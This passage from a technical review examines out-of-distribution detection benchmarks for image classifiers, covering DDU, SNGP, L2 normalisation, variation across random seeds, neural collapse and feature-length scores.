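| Density with one shared covariance | 98.41 | 82.90 | 82.48 | 92.53 | 68.86 |

When the plain network is trained on CIFAR-10, switching from entropy to density gains 1.6 to 2.2 points. Adding spectral normalisation, which supposedly prevents feature collapse, gains another 1.8 points on SVHN but less than half a point on the two near-OOD datasets.

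The CIFAR-100 results are more confusing. Against SVHN, spectral normalisation doesn't improve detection with density, but it improves detection with softmax entropy by eight points. Against Tiny ImageNet, density without normalisation does worse than plain softmax entropy, and normalisation improves it by five points. This gain, in one of the table's five columns, is the table's clearest support for constraining the features.

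The bottom row shows a larger effect. Giving each class its own covariance matrix, instead of a shared one, gains more than eight points on the two harder CIFAR-10 columns and 14 points on CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet. On SVHN the shared matrix is better, by 0.6 and 5.0 points. As with the Mahalanobis results of Sun and colleagues, testing only on SVHN would be misleading because it would favour the shared matrix, which does much worse on images that resemble the training data.

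The success of separate matrices is a little surprising, because a symmetric matrix for 640 features has 205,120 distinct entries and CIFAR-100 provides only 500 training images per class to estimate them. A covariance matrix computed from 500 vectors in 640 dimensions has no inverse, so the density formula fails unless one adjusts the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal. Results on CIFAR-100 may therefore depend on the adjustment used.

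Mukhoti and colleagues noticed that spectral normalisation contributed little, and suggested that the residual connections might matter more. Their evidence is that the density score of a VGG-16, an older architecture without residual connections, never beat the predictive entropy of a VGG-16 ensemble. But on CIFAR-10, density beat the single VGG-16's softmax entropy by 3.5 to 4.1 points, a larger gain than on the plain Wide-ResNet. On CIFAR-100, it was one to two points worse than softmax entropy. The experiment can't isolate the effect of residual connections, because VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier (73.5% against 80.3% on CIFAR-100) and differs from a Wide-ResNet in many other ways.

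The most direct test of the original question is to compute both scores from SNGP's own features. If SNGP's results come from its feature space, fitting Gaussians to those features should do at least as well as the special output layer.

| Score on SNGP's features | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
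| SNGP's output layer | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| Gaussian density | 96.47 | 89.97 | 90.3 | 87.34 | 79.62 |

The density score is better in four columns, by 0.3 to 2.5 points, and worse by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The conclusion that special output layers are unnecessary for good results on these benchmarks therefore seems well supported. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that a constrained feature space is crucial, because on most dataset pairs spectral normalisation mattered less than either replacing softmax entropy with a density score or giving each class its own covariance matrix.

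Feature space singularity distance, another single-network method, performs comparably to DDU. It reached 97.24% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 87.64% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it was marginally ahead of DDU.

### Ambiguous images

Mukhoti and colleagues make a second argument for density, which the CIFAR results barely test. A high softmax entropy can mean that an image is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar. If the ID images include many ambiguous ones, ranking by entropy will mix them with the OOD images.

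They support this with a result about ensembles. The predictive entropy of an ensemble is the sum of its mutual information and the average entropy of its members. Suppose two images have the same predictive entropy, but the members disagree more about the first. The first image then has higher mutual information, so the average entropy of the members must be lower for it. At least one member must therefore have lower entropy for the first image than for the second.

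The earlier two-network example shows how this happens. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous image, each has an entropy of 0.69. If they output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for an unfamiliar image, each has an entropy of only 0.33. Either network alone would therefore rank the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the ambiguous one. The proof doesn't show how often this occurs with real photographs. Softmax entropy still separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94%.

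To show the problem, Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Half its images are ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half are blends of two digits, made by a generative network, that could plausibly be either. They trained three classifiers on it and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the OOD data. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
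|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16 | 84.04 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01 | 99.91 |

Softmax entropy gives almost the same mediocre result for all three networks, because clothing and ambiguous digits get similar entropies. Density works almost perfectly with the ResNet but worse than entropy with LeNet, a small early network. This is the paper's best demonstration that density needs a suitable feature space. Including a plain ResNet-18 in the table would make it more convincing, because the comparison changes the architecture and the normalisation together.

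A second experiment used the scores to choose training data, which is called active learning. The classifier starts with 20 labelled digits, and at each step the five images with the highest uncertainty are labelled and added to the training set. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With density as the score, test accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels, while with softmax entropy it never got above about 50%. If a score is high for ambiguous images, most of the images it selects are ambiguous, and the classifier learns very little from them. The gap was smaller when the pool contained only ordinary digits. Reaching 90% accuracy then took 160 labels with density and 245 with softmax entropy.

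These experiments show that the failure is possible, but their designers chose how severe to make it. Few real datasets contain sixty ambiguous images for every clear one. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that predictive entropy is a good OOD score when the ID images are mostly unambiguous. That would explain why the ensemble's entropy beats its mutual information on four of the five dataset pairs in the main table, including CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

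The construction of Dirty-MNIST also favours some scores. Mukhoti and colleagues filtered the generated digits by the mutual information of an ensemble to remove meaningless blends. This filter discards ID images on which networks disagree, which mutual information, and perhaps density, would have wrongly flagged as OOD.

### The ImageNet-O test

The choice of images is a bigger concern in the ImageNet test, which takes its OOD images from the ImageNet-O dataset. The ensembles here have three networks each, and the table again gives the AUROC in percent.

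| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy | DDU | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.42 | 55.76 | 71.29 | 60.3 | 62.43 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 52.71 | 57.13 | 73.12 | 60.45 | 64.81 |
| VGG-16 | 50.67 | 52.04 | 54.32 | 58.74 | 60.56 |

DDU leads softmax entropy by 20 points with both residual networks, twice its largest lead in the CIFAR comparison. But softmax entropy performs at chance level for all three networks, which is odd because the maximum softmax score averaged 81.55% in the results that Park and colleagues collected with ImageNet-1K as the training set. Something about the ImageNet-O images makes them unusually hard to detect with softmax scores.

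Mukhoti and colleagues don't discuss how the images in ImageNet-O were chosen, and the choice could produce this result by itself. Selecting OOD images to which a classifier assigns high confidence can lower the AUROC even when the detector stays the same. In the ten-image example from the first section, the AUROC is 0.84. Keeping only the two OOD images that look most familiar, which outrank three and four of the five ID images, lowers it to 0.70. Keeping only the most familiar-looking one lowers it to 0.60.

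Selecting images this way lowers the measured performance of the score used to select them, and of any score that tends to fail on the same images. Energy and an ensemble's entropy both depend on the logits, so they would do worse too. A feature-density score would be less affected, to the extent that its errors fall on different images. DDU could then lead by a wide margin on the selected images and by very little on OOD images in general. The near-chance figures for softmax entropy are what one would expect from such a selection, but they don't prove it, since some collections of images may be that difficult anyway.

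A test set of this kind is still useful for checking whether a detector catches images on which softmax confidence fails, and 71% is well above chance. But the result can't be used to estimate how much better DDU would be than softmax confidence on the OOD images that an ImageNet classifier would ordinarily receive.

Comparisons between density scores are safer because neither score depends on softmax confidence. With the ResNet-50, separate covariance matrices give 71.29% and a shared one gives 61.68%, in line with the harder CIFAR pairs. DDU can be compared across networks for the same reason. Its score is 17 points lower with the VGG-16 than with the ResNet-50 and falls below both ensemble scores, although the two networks differ by only about two points in classification accuracy. How well a density score works on ImageNet-O therefore depends heavily on the network that supplies the features,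 and is hard to predict from classification accuracy.

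## Worst results across fifteen random initialisations

Mukhoti and colleagues averaged their results over 25 networks, but most people who use the method will train only one. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023), Haas, Yolland and Rabus examined how much single networks differ from such an average. They added one step to the network in the DDU code, trained fifteen networks from different seeds for each setting, and reported the lowest, highest and mean AUROC for each group. The added step raised the lowest AUROC, though in one case it lowered the mean. Networks with the step trained for 60 or 100 epochs instead of 350.

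### The added step

The step is L2 normalisation, which scales the feature vector to length one before the final classification layer. That layer then receives only the vector's direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same input. Sun and colleagues used the same scaling for their nearest-neighbour score, but Haas and colleagues build it into the network, so the weights adapt to it during training. They sometimes call the step "L2 regularization", although that term usually means a penalty on large weights.

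All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The baseline is a ResNet18 or ResNet50 (residual networks with 18 and 50 layers) trained for 350 epochs without normalisation, as in the original DDU experiments. With normalisation, the ResNet18s trained for 60 epochs and the ResNet50s for 100. To separate the effect of normalisation from that of shorter training, Haas and colleagues also trained networks for these shorter periods without normalisation.

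### Results on house numbers

The table gives the AUROC in percent for ResNet50 with SVHN as the OOD dataset. The figures come from the September 2022 revision of the preprint.

| Fifteen ResNet50s | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 epochs, no normalisation | 90.3 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| 100 epochs, normalised | 92.7 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Change | +2.4 | −1.0 | −3.2 |

With normalisation, the worst result is higher, but the mean and the best result are lower. The best of the fifteen normalised networks only equals the average baseline network. Reporting only the minimum would make normalisation look like a clear improvement, while reporting only the mean would make it look like a slight loss in exchange for shorter training.

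After 60 epochs, the normalised ResNet18s had a higher mean AUROC than the 350-epoch baseline, and their minimum AUROC was 4.7 points higher. They were 0.8 points less accurate than the baseline at classifying CIFAR-10 images, whereas the normalised ResNet50s were slightly more accurate than their baseline.

The trade-off also depends on the OOD images. With CIFAR-100 in place of SVHN, normalisation raises the mean for ResNet50 too, so there is no trade-off between the average and the worst case.

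Shorter training alone doesn't explain the higher minimum. When networks with and without normalisation trained for the same short period, the normalised ones had a higher mean and minimum in both accuracy and AUROC. The gap in the minimum was larger than against the 350-epoch baseline, because stopping early without normalisation gives worse detectors.

### What one network can expect

Someone who deploys a single network may get one with an AUROC of 90.3%, even though the average is 95.5%. They usually can't tell how good their network is, because measuring its AUROC requires OOD images and they don't know which ones the system will receive.

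The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds is about 2.6 points for the baseline ResNet50s and 0.7 points for the normalised ones. If AUROC were normally distributed in each group, about 17% of baseline networks would fall below 93%, compared with under 2% of normalised networks. For a system that needs at least 93%, normalisation is the better choice.

If the requirement is instead an AUROC above 96%, the baseline does better. About 42% of baseline networks would meet it, compared with fewer than 2% of the normalised ones. In a random pairing of one network from each group, the baseline network would also have the higher AUROC about 64% of the time. Preferring the normalised version therefore means caring more about avoiding a poor network than about typical performance. That seems reasonable for a safety check, where a poor detector may do more harm than an excellent one does good, but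 it is a judgement about consequences, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The choice also changes for someone who can train several networks and has OOD images resembling those the system will receive. They can keep the best network, so the best result matters more to them than the worst. The best result here is 98.7% without normalisation and 95.5% with it. This advantage depends on the validation images, since a network chosen for its results on house numbers may be ordinary on other images.

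The worst result across seeds is also different from the worst result across OOD datasets. A network could be the best of the fifteen on SVHN and the worst on CIFAR-100.

### The minimum depends on how many networks one trains

A sixteenth network could score below the lowest AUROC of the fifteen, so that figure is not a "lower bound", as Haas and colleagues call it. Adding seeds can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a study with more seeds will tend to report a lower worst result for the same method.

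For normal distributions, the expected size of this effect is known. Among fifteen draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\min] \approx \mu - 1.74\,\sigma.$$

For the ResNet50s, this predicts minimums of 91.0% and 93.3%, close to the observed 90.3% and 92.7%. The table lists the minimums predicted from the same two distributions for other numbers of seeds.

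| Number of seeds | Expected minimum, baseline | Expected minimum, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| 5 | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| 15 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| 25 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| 100 | 89.0 | 92.7 |

The baseline is a point ahead with one seed, level with two, and almost four points behind with a hundred. Only the number of seeds changes between the rows. Two minimums are comparable only if they come from the same number of networks, so the minimum of these fifteen can't be compared with the minimum of five from another study.

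By the same formula, the normalised ResNet50s' lower mean would by itself have reduced the minimum by 1.0 point, while their smaller spread adds $1.74 \times (2.6 - 0.7)$, or 3.3 points. The net gain of 2.3 points is almost exactly what Haas and colleagues observed, so the higher minimum on SVHN comes entirely from the reduced spread.

The true distributions probably aren't normal. The worst baseline network is 5.2 points below the mean and the best is 3.2 points above it, and the normalised networks are similarly skewed. Some skew is expected because an AUROC can't exceed 100%. Both observed minimums are 0.6 or 0.7 points below the normal prediction, so the calculation may slightly overestimate the worst results, though by a similar amount for each group.

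### Other ways to report the spread

If sixteen networks are trained with the same recipe, each is equally likely to be the worst. A sixteenth network therefore has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of scoring below the lowest of the first fifteen. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

This is an average over all the groups of fifteen one might have trained, and the guarantee for a single group is weaker. If a share $q$ of all possible networks falls below some value, the chance that all fifteen trained networks land above it is $(1-q)^{15}$. That chance is 5% when $q$ is 18%, so we can be 95% confident only that at most 18% of future networks will do worse than the observed minimum. Lowering the 18% to 5% at the same confidence would require training 59 networks.

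A low quantile, such as the AUROC that 90% of networks exceed, is a better target than the minimum because extra seeds make the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it. If the results are normally distributed, this value is 92.2% for the baseline and 93.6% for the normalised networks. With fifteen seeds, the estimate is still rough because it depends mostly on the two lowest results.

The standard deviation uses all fifteen results, so it is less sensitive to one unlucky network. The approximate calculation below compares how well the ResNet50 data support each of the three changes. The last column shows how much each change would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds.

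| Quantity | Change with normalisation (points) | Typical variation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | +2.4 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | −1.9 | 0.5 |

The fall in the mean could easily be chance, and the rise in the minimum, taken alone, isn't much more certain. The reduction in spread is nearly four times its typical variation. Skewed data make that figure less exact, but the reduction is still the best supported of the three findings, and the ResNet18 results agree with it. It would have been better to lead with the reduction in spread, because it explains most of the rise in the minimum.

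Publishing all fifteen AUROCs would be better than any of these summaries, because readers could then compute whichever quantile matters to them. The list would take one extra line in an appendix.

Fifteen seeds also cover only part of the possible variation, because all the networks learned from the same 50,000 images with the same settings. If a hospital collects its own training images, its results will also depend on which images it happens to collect, and the CIFAR-10 results do not measure that effect.

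### Standard deviation and standard error in the DDU results

A plus-or-minus figure after a mean can stand for two quite different things. The standard deviation $s$ describes how much individual networks differ. The standard error describes how precisely the experiment has measured the mean of all networks:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 25 runs, the standard deviation is five times the standard error. More runs shrink the standard error towards zero but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because training more networks doesn't make their results more consistent.

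Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.77 ± 0.35 for DDU with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. If 0.35 is a standard deviation, nearly every network lies within a point of the average, and even the worst is close to it. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation is 1.75 points, and the worst of the 25 networks should score about 91.3%.

Two comparisons suggest that the reported 0.35 is a standard error. First, the 350-epoch baseline of Haas and colleagues uses essentially the same recipe and has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. That is compatible with a true standard deviation near 1.75, but if the true value were 0.35, the same recipe would be about seven times as variable in one laboratory as in the other.

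The second comparison uses classification accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues report 95.98 ± 0.02% for the plain Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, or about 402 mistakes on 10,000 test images. If ±0.02 is a standard deviation, the number of mistakes typically varies by only two images from one seed to the next, which is hard to believe because networks from different seeds misclassify partly different images. If it is a standard error, the number varies by ten images, which is plausible.

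The SNGP entries fit this reading less well. SNGP's result with the Wide-ResNet on SVHN is 94.0 ± 1.3, which would imply a standard deviation of 6.5 points across 25 runs. A few SNGP runs may have gone badly wrong, or there may have been fewer than 25 of them. Judging from the numbers, the plus-or-minus figures are probably standard errors, at least for DDU and the softmax networks.

In the same figures, the random seed affects results far more on some OOD datasets than on others. All the networks in this table were trained on CIFAR-10.

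| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, softmax entropy | 94.44 ± 0.43 | 89.39 ± 0.06 | 88.42 ± 0.05 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, DDU | 97.86 ± 0.19 | 91.34 ± 0.04 | 91.07 ± 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, softmax entropy | 93.80 ± 0.41 | 88.91 ± 0.07 | 88.32 ± 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 94.77 ± 0.35 | 89.98 ± 0.17 | 89.12 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble entropy | 94.75 ± 0.39 | 89.87 ± 0.06 | 88.69 ± 0.05 |

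The uncertainty on SVHN is two to nine times that on the two near-OOD datasets, whichever quantity the plus-or-minus sign denotes. A study of worst cases on SVHN therefore uses the dataset where chance affects the results most. The uncertainty may be larger because house numbers look so unlike the training images that nothing in training determines where the network places them, whereas CIFAR-100 images share many features with CIFAR-10.

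Some differences between methods now look less certain. With the ResNet-50, DDU leads softmax entropy by 0.97 points on SVHN, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.54. The lead on CIFAR-100 is similar, at 1.07 points, but its standard error is only 0.18, so that result is much more certain. With the Wide-ResNet, DDU's lead of 0.2 points over SNGP on CIFAR-100 could also be due to chance, since SNGP's figure there is 91.13 ± 0.15.

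These comparisons used 25 runs, while many papers use three or fewer. Suppose two research groups each train the unnormalised ResNet50 three times and report the mean AUROC on SVHN. With a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs, their means would differ by more than two points about a third of the time, even though both groups used the same method. Many claimed improvements on SVHN are no larger than two points.

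### Neural collapse

Haas and colleagues suspected that normalisation works by changing the arrangement of the features. Their explanation relies on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of later work, places the start of this terminal phase at the point where the classifier makes no more errors on its training images. If training continues beyond that point, the features tend towards a very regular arrangement with four properties:

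- The feature vectors of each class concentrate around the class mean, so the variation within a class shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart from each other as possible.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up picking the class whose mean is nearest.

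The arrangement in the second property is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means is

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Three class means form an equilateral triangle, with an angle of 120 degrees between each pair, measured from the triangle's centre. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the angle between each pair is about 96 degrees.

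Neural collapse is easily confused with feature collapse, in which an OOD image gets nearly the same feature vector as a training image. In neural collapse, training images of the same class get nearly the same vector as each other, which could help detection. For example, if a class has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some direction, an OOD image one unit from the class mean in that direction is two standard deviations away and hardly stands out. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the OOD image doesn't move, it is ten standard deviations away.

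This argument assumes that the OOD image doesn't move. A network that learns to ignore all the differences between one truck and another may also learn to ignore the differences between a truck and a bus. The bus, which is the OOD image here, then moves towards the class mean along with the trucks. Tighter classes help only if they shrink faster than the OOD images approach them.

Neural collapse also conflicts with the theory behind DDU, which requires different inputs to have different features. Under complete neural collapse, two different photographs of trucks have the same feature vector. If detection improves as networks approach neural collapse, preserving input distances can't fully explain why density scores work.

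Normalisation plausibly speeds up collapse because it closes off an easy way to reduce the training loss. Consider two classes and an image that the network already classifies correctly. Let the feature vector have length $r$, and let $g$ be the logit gap per unit of length in favour of the correct class. Leaving out constant terms, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-rg}\bigr).$$

With $g = 0.5$, doubling the length of the vector from 4 to 8 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the vector's direction. If normalisation fixes the length at one, the network can lower the loss only by increasing $g$, either by enlarging the weights of the final layer or by turning the features towards the right class. Turning the features also brings those of each class together.

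### Testing the link

The measurements are consistent with this account. By nearly every measure of neural collapse, the normalised ResNet18s had collapsed further after 60 epochs than the ordinary ones had after 350. Ordinary networks trained for only 60 epochs showed much less collapse and had much lower AUROCs.

In the ordinary ResNet18s, collapse and AUROC rose together at first. This is only a correlation, and almost anything that changes during training would correlate with AUROC. Between epochs 150 and 350 the correlation disappeared, and in some networks detection got worse while collapse continued. The lowest AUROC among the fifteen seeds did seem to rise slowly as training went on.

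Haas and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed neural collapse directly. They took the fifteen ordinary ResNet18s after 50 epochs and trained two copies of each for another 20 epochs. The control copies continued with the usual cross-entropy loss, while the intervention copies replaced it with a loss built from the measures of neural collapse. Both groups used the same learning rates, because an earlier drop in the learning rate had already been seen to raise the AUROC. The rate started at a tenth of the original and fell by another factor of ten after ten epochs.

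The intervention copies collapsed much further, while their cross-entropy loss and training accuracy stayed about the same. After two epochs their AUROC had risen by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for the controls. The controls never gained more than 1.7 points on average, even with all 20 epochs. (A figure caption in the preprint gives the intervention gain as 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, ten times too large. The caption also calls it 4.75 times the control gain of 0.008, which works only for 0.038.)

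Starting both copies from the same network is a good design because it removes the seed differences that make the other comparisons noisy. The result is decent evidence that pushing a half-trained network towards collapse improves detection. It doesn't show which of the four properties is responsible, because the loss promoted several of them together.

The gains also faded, with nearly all the intervention copies past their peak AUROC after five epochs. No measure of collapse, alone or in combination, tracked the AUROC directly, so stopping at the peak would require monitoring the AUROC on OOD images during training. Even in this experiment, which was designed to support the link between collapse and detection, more collapse did not always mean better detection.

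Normalisation increases collapse, and inducing collapse briefly improves detection, but normalisation could still work mainly in some other way. Testing that would require normalised networks with their collapse suppressed. If they kept their advantage, collapse would not be the explanation. Haas and colleagues say that neural collapse is not a complete explanation, and they leave the precise mechanism to future work. Their intervention also concerns the average gain of ResNet18s, so it doesn't explain why normalised ResNet50s vary so much less between seeds, which is the more striking result on SVHN.

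### Collapse in later studies

A larger study, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), found a more regular relationship by comparing layers instead of training times. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan trained a VGG17, a network without residual connections, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured the collapse of each layer's features and how useful those features were for OOD detection and what they call OOD generalisation, using four OOD datasets. In OOD generalisation, a small new classifier learns to recognise the classes of another dataset from the frozen features.

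Layers with stronger collapse were better for detection (correlation 0.77) and worse for generalisation (correlation −0.60). The worse generalisation makes sense because collapse removes the variation within classes. If a network maps all dogs to one point, a new classifier can't use that layer's output to tell breeds apart.

"Generalisation" here means only learning new classes. A layer could do badly at this and still classify new images of the old classes perfectly well. The collapse therefore matters mainly for systems that must flag unfamiliar objects and then learn to recognise them, and matters little for a fixed classifier with an OOD warning.

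The correlation between layers is weaker causal evidence than the intervention on the ResNet18s. Later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides collapse, including how directly the training labels shape them, so detection could well improve with depth for other reasons.

Harun and colleagues respond to the trade-off by giving each task its own layer. They attach an extra block, the projector, between the main network and the classifier. The projector has fixed weights in the simplex arrangement, which encourages collapse there, and detection uses the output of the whole network. In the main network, an added loss term works against collapse by pushing each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch of $N$ images:

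$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert_2,$$

where $\bar{z}_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$ scaled to length one. If two vectors are 0.1 apart, their distance contributes 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.01 it contributes 4.6, so the penalty grows without limit as the features converge. Harun and colleagues report that the combination does well at both tasks. For a density score like DDU's, this means that the choice of layer could matter as much as the amount of collapse in the network as a whole.

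Other researchers have built detectors that use the collapsed arrangement itself. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* observes that centred ID features line up with the classifier's weight vectors. Its score combines this alignment with the length of the feature vector, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace*.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, an extra training loss that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre, made OOD detection worse. The paper's own detector uses L2 normalisation and Mahalanobis distances on features from several layers, but no loss that explicitly pulls each class's features together.

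This is less contradictory than it seems, because CenterLoss promotes only the first property of neural collapse, tight classes, and does not spread the class means apart. The ResNet18 intervention also made detection worse when it ran for more than a few epochs. Both results fit the idea that some collapse helps, but too much of it, or the wrong kind, pulls OOD images into the class clusters as well.

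Papers that cite Haas and colleagues disagree about what they found. *Don't Collapse Your Features* and Harun and colleagues cite the work as showing that normalisation induces collapse and improves detection, which is correct. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it for nearly the opposite claim, that features close to neural collapse harm the separation of ID from OOD images and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. The decline after five epochs of direct collapse training gives some support to the claim that collapse is harmful, but normalisation can't be repairing that harm, since the normalised networks had collapsed further than the ordinary ones.

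Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) later made more modest claims for the method in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*. They describe it as capable "for some models and datasets" and say that it doesn't reach the state of the art. They recommend it mainly for its simplicity, since it takes two additional lines of code.

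## Comparing detectors by training cost

The same two lines of code also yield a new detection score. In the follow-up paper, whose journal version appeared in January 2024, Haas and colleagues again scale the feature vectors to length one during training. At test time they score each image by the length its vector had before the scaling, and a short vector counts as unfamiliar:

$$S_{\text{length}}(x) = -\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2.$$

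The case for the score rests on its simplicity and short training time, since a ResNet18 trained for 60 epochs performs nearly as well as detectors that need much more computation. Whether this is a saving depends on which resources one counts.

### Why length separates the images

Ordinary cross-entropy training pushes feature vectors towards equal lengths as part of neural collapse, which leaves little information in the length. With normalisation, the loss $L$ depends only on the direction of the feature vector $z$, so its gradient is at right angles to $z$:

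$$\Bigl\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\, z \Bigr\rangle = 0.$$

Adding a perpendicular step to a vector always lengthens it. For example, adding a step of 2 units to a vector of length 10 gives a length of $\sqrt{104}$, or about 10.2. Haas and colleagues argue that training adjusts the network most for visual features that many images share, so images with those features get long vectors, while OOD images, which have fewer of them, get short ones.

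This is only approximate, because training changes the weights, which all images share, rather than each vector separately. As a check, Haas and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 training images by final vector length and found that the longest vectors had moved most during training, as measured by squared distance. But if a vector of length 30 and one of length 10 turn through the same angle, the squared distance is nine times as large for the longer one, so part of the pattern follows from length alone.

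Normalised training clearly separates ID from OOD images by feature length. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same method in *T2FNorm*, though they mostly apply existing scores such as softmax and energy to the unscaled features. In their ResNet18s for CIFAR-10, the average feature length was 6.16 for ID images and 5.43 for OOD images with ordinary training, compared with 0.90 and 0.15 with normalised training.

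### The comparison table

These rows come from the main comparison in the follow-up paper. All the classifiers are for CIFAR-10, and AUROC and accuracy are in percent.

| Detector | Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length, 60 epochs | ResNet18 | 97.4 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Feature length, 100 epochs | ResNet50 | 98.6 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
| LogitNorm+ | ResNet18 | 97.1 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
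| Mahalanobis | ResNet34 | 99.1 | 90.5 | – |
| Nearest neighbour, contrastive training | ResNet18 | 99.5 | – | 95.1 |
| ERD++ | Three ResNet20s | 100 | 95.0 | – |
| Mahalanobis on a pretrained transformer | ResNet50 with ViT-B | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.7 |

Haas and colleagues place the last three in "a different computation class" because they need extra training, several networks or a far larger model. Even without those three, feature length doesn't rank first, since LogitNorm+ uses the same ResNet18 and is better on CIFAR-100 and more accurate. Feature length is still claimed to get a similar result from less training, but the table doesn't list the other detectors' epochs or training hours.

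The grouping is also rough. The usual ResNet20 for CIFAR images has about 0.3 million weights, compared with 11 million in a ResNet18. If ERD++ uses that version, its three networks together have far fewer weights than the single ResNet18, although ERD++ may still take a lot of compute to train.

Haas and colleagues trained LogitNorm+ themselves and copied the other methods' figures from the original papers, so each copied figure reflects the network, image augmentation and tuning used in its paper. For example, the Mahalanobis entry matches the result for Lee and colleagues' most heavily tuned variant, which scored five points higher on SVHN than their plain one.

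Copying published baseline figures isn't always misleading. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026), which concerns video, retrained the baselines with their official code over three seeds and got results very similar to the published ones. This shows that the published figures were reproducible, but reproducible figures can still come from training runs of very different cost.

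The transformer's training compute depends on whether pretraining is counted. Someone who downloads the pretrained network only has to adapt it to CIFAR-10, while someone who trains it from scratch must also do the pretraining. Both figures are worth reporting, but neither measures how good the detection score is. Comparing the scores themselves would require applying them all to the same pretrained network. The large photograph collection used for pretraining may also have included many CIFAR-100 classes, which would make the test images more familiar to the network than the label "OOD" suggests.

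### A control of the same length

If a detector does better after a short training run with a new component than after a long run without it, either the component or the shorter training could explain the improvement. A short run without the component can show which. Haas and colleagues include one for the ResNet18, so their runs cover short and long training, each with and without the component. They train on CIFAR-10 and use feature length as the score throughout.

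| ResNet18 | 60 epochs | 350 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on SVHN, ordinary | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| AUROC on SVHN, normalised | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| AUROC on CIFAR-100, ordinary | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| AUROC on CIFAR-100, normalised | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Accuracy, normalised | 92.6 | 93.4 |

With short training, the ordinary network loses 12 points on SVHN and almost 4 points of accuracy, while the normalised network loses less than a point of accuracy and gains slightly on SVHN. Normalisation therefore seems to make short training workable, but the paper has no control trained for an equally short time to compare with its 100-epoch ResNet50s.

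The size of the gain depends on how the ordinary network is scored, and feature length is a poor score for it. Haas and colleagues report 85.8% on SVHN and 77.7% on CIFAR-100 for ordinary ResNet50s scored this way after 350 epochs. In the DDU comparison, similar networks scored by softmax entropy reached 93.8% and 88.9%. The 100-epoch normalised ResNet50 beats the feature-length results by almost 13 points on each dataset, but the softmax-entropy results by only 4.8 and 1.5 points.

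This comparison uses results from two laboratories, so it is only a rough guide. But a fair baseline should use the best available score for each network, as a user would. Haas and colleagues say that normalisation improves softmax scores too, but they give no softmax figures for the ordinary networks. The published text still contains a note to add a table of these figures.

The advantage also shrinks on a harder training set. With both ResNet18s trained on Tiny ImageNet for 60 epochs, normalisation raised the AUROC on SVHN from 65.7% to 85.4% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 63.5% to 62.0%. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%, a large loss for a detector meant to be used alongside a working classifier.

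### What an epoch costs

The computation in a training run is roughly

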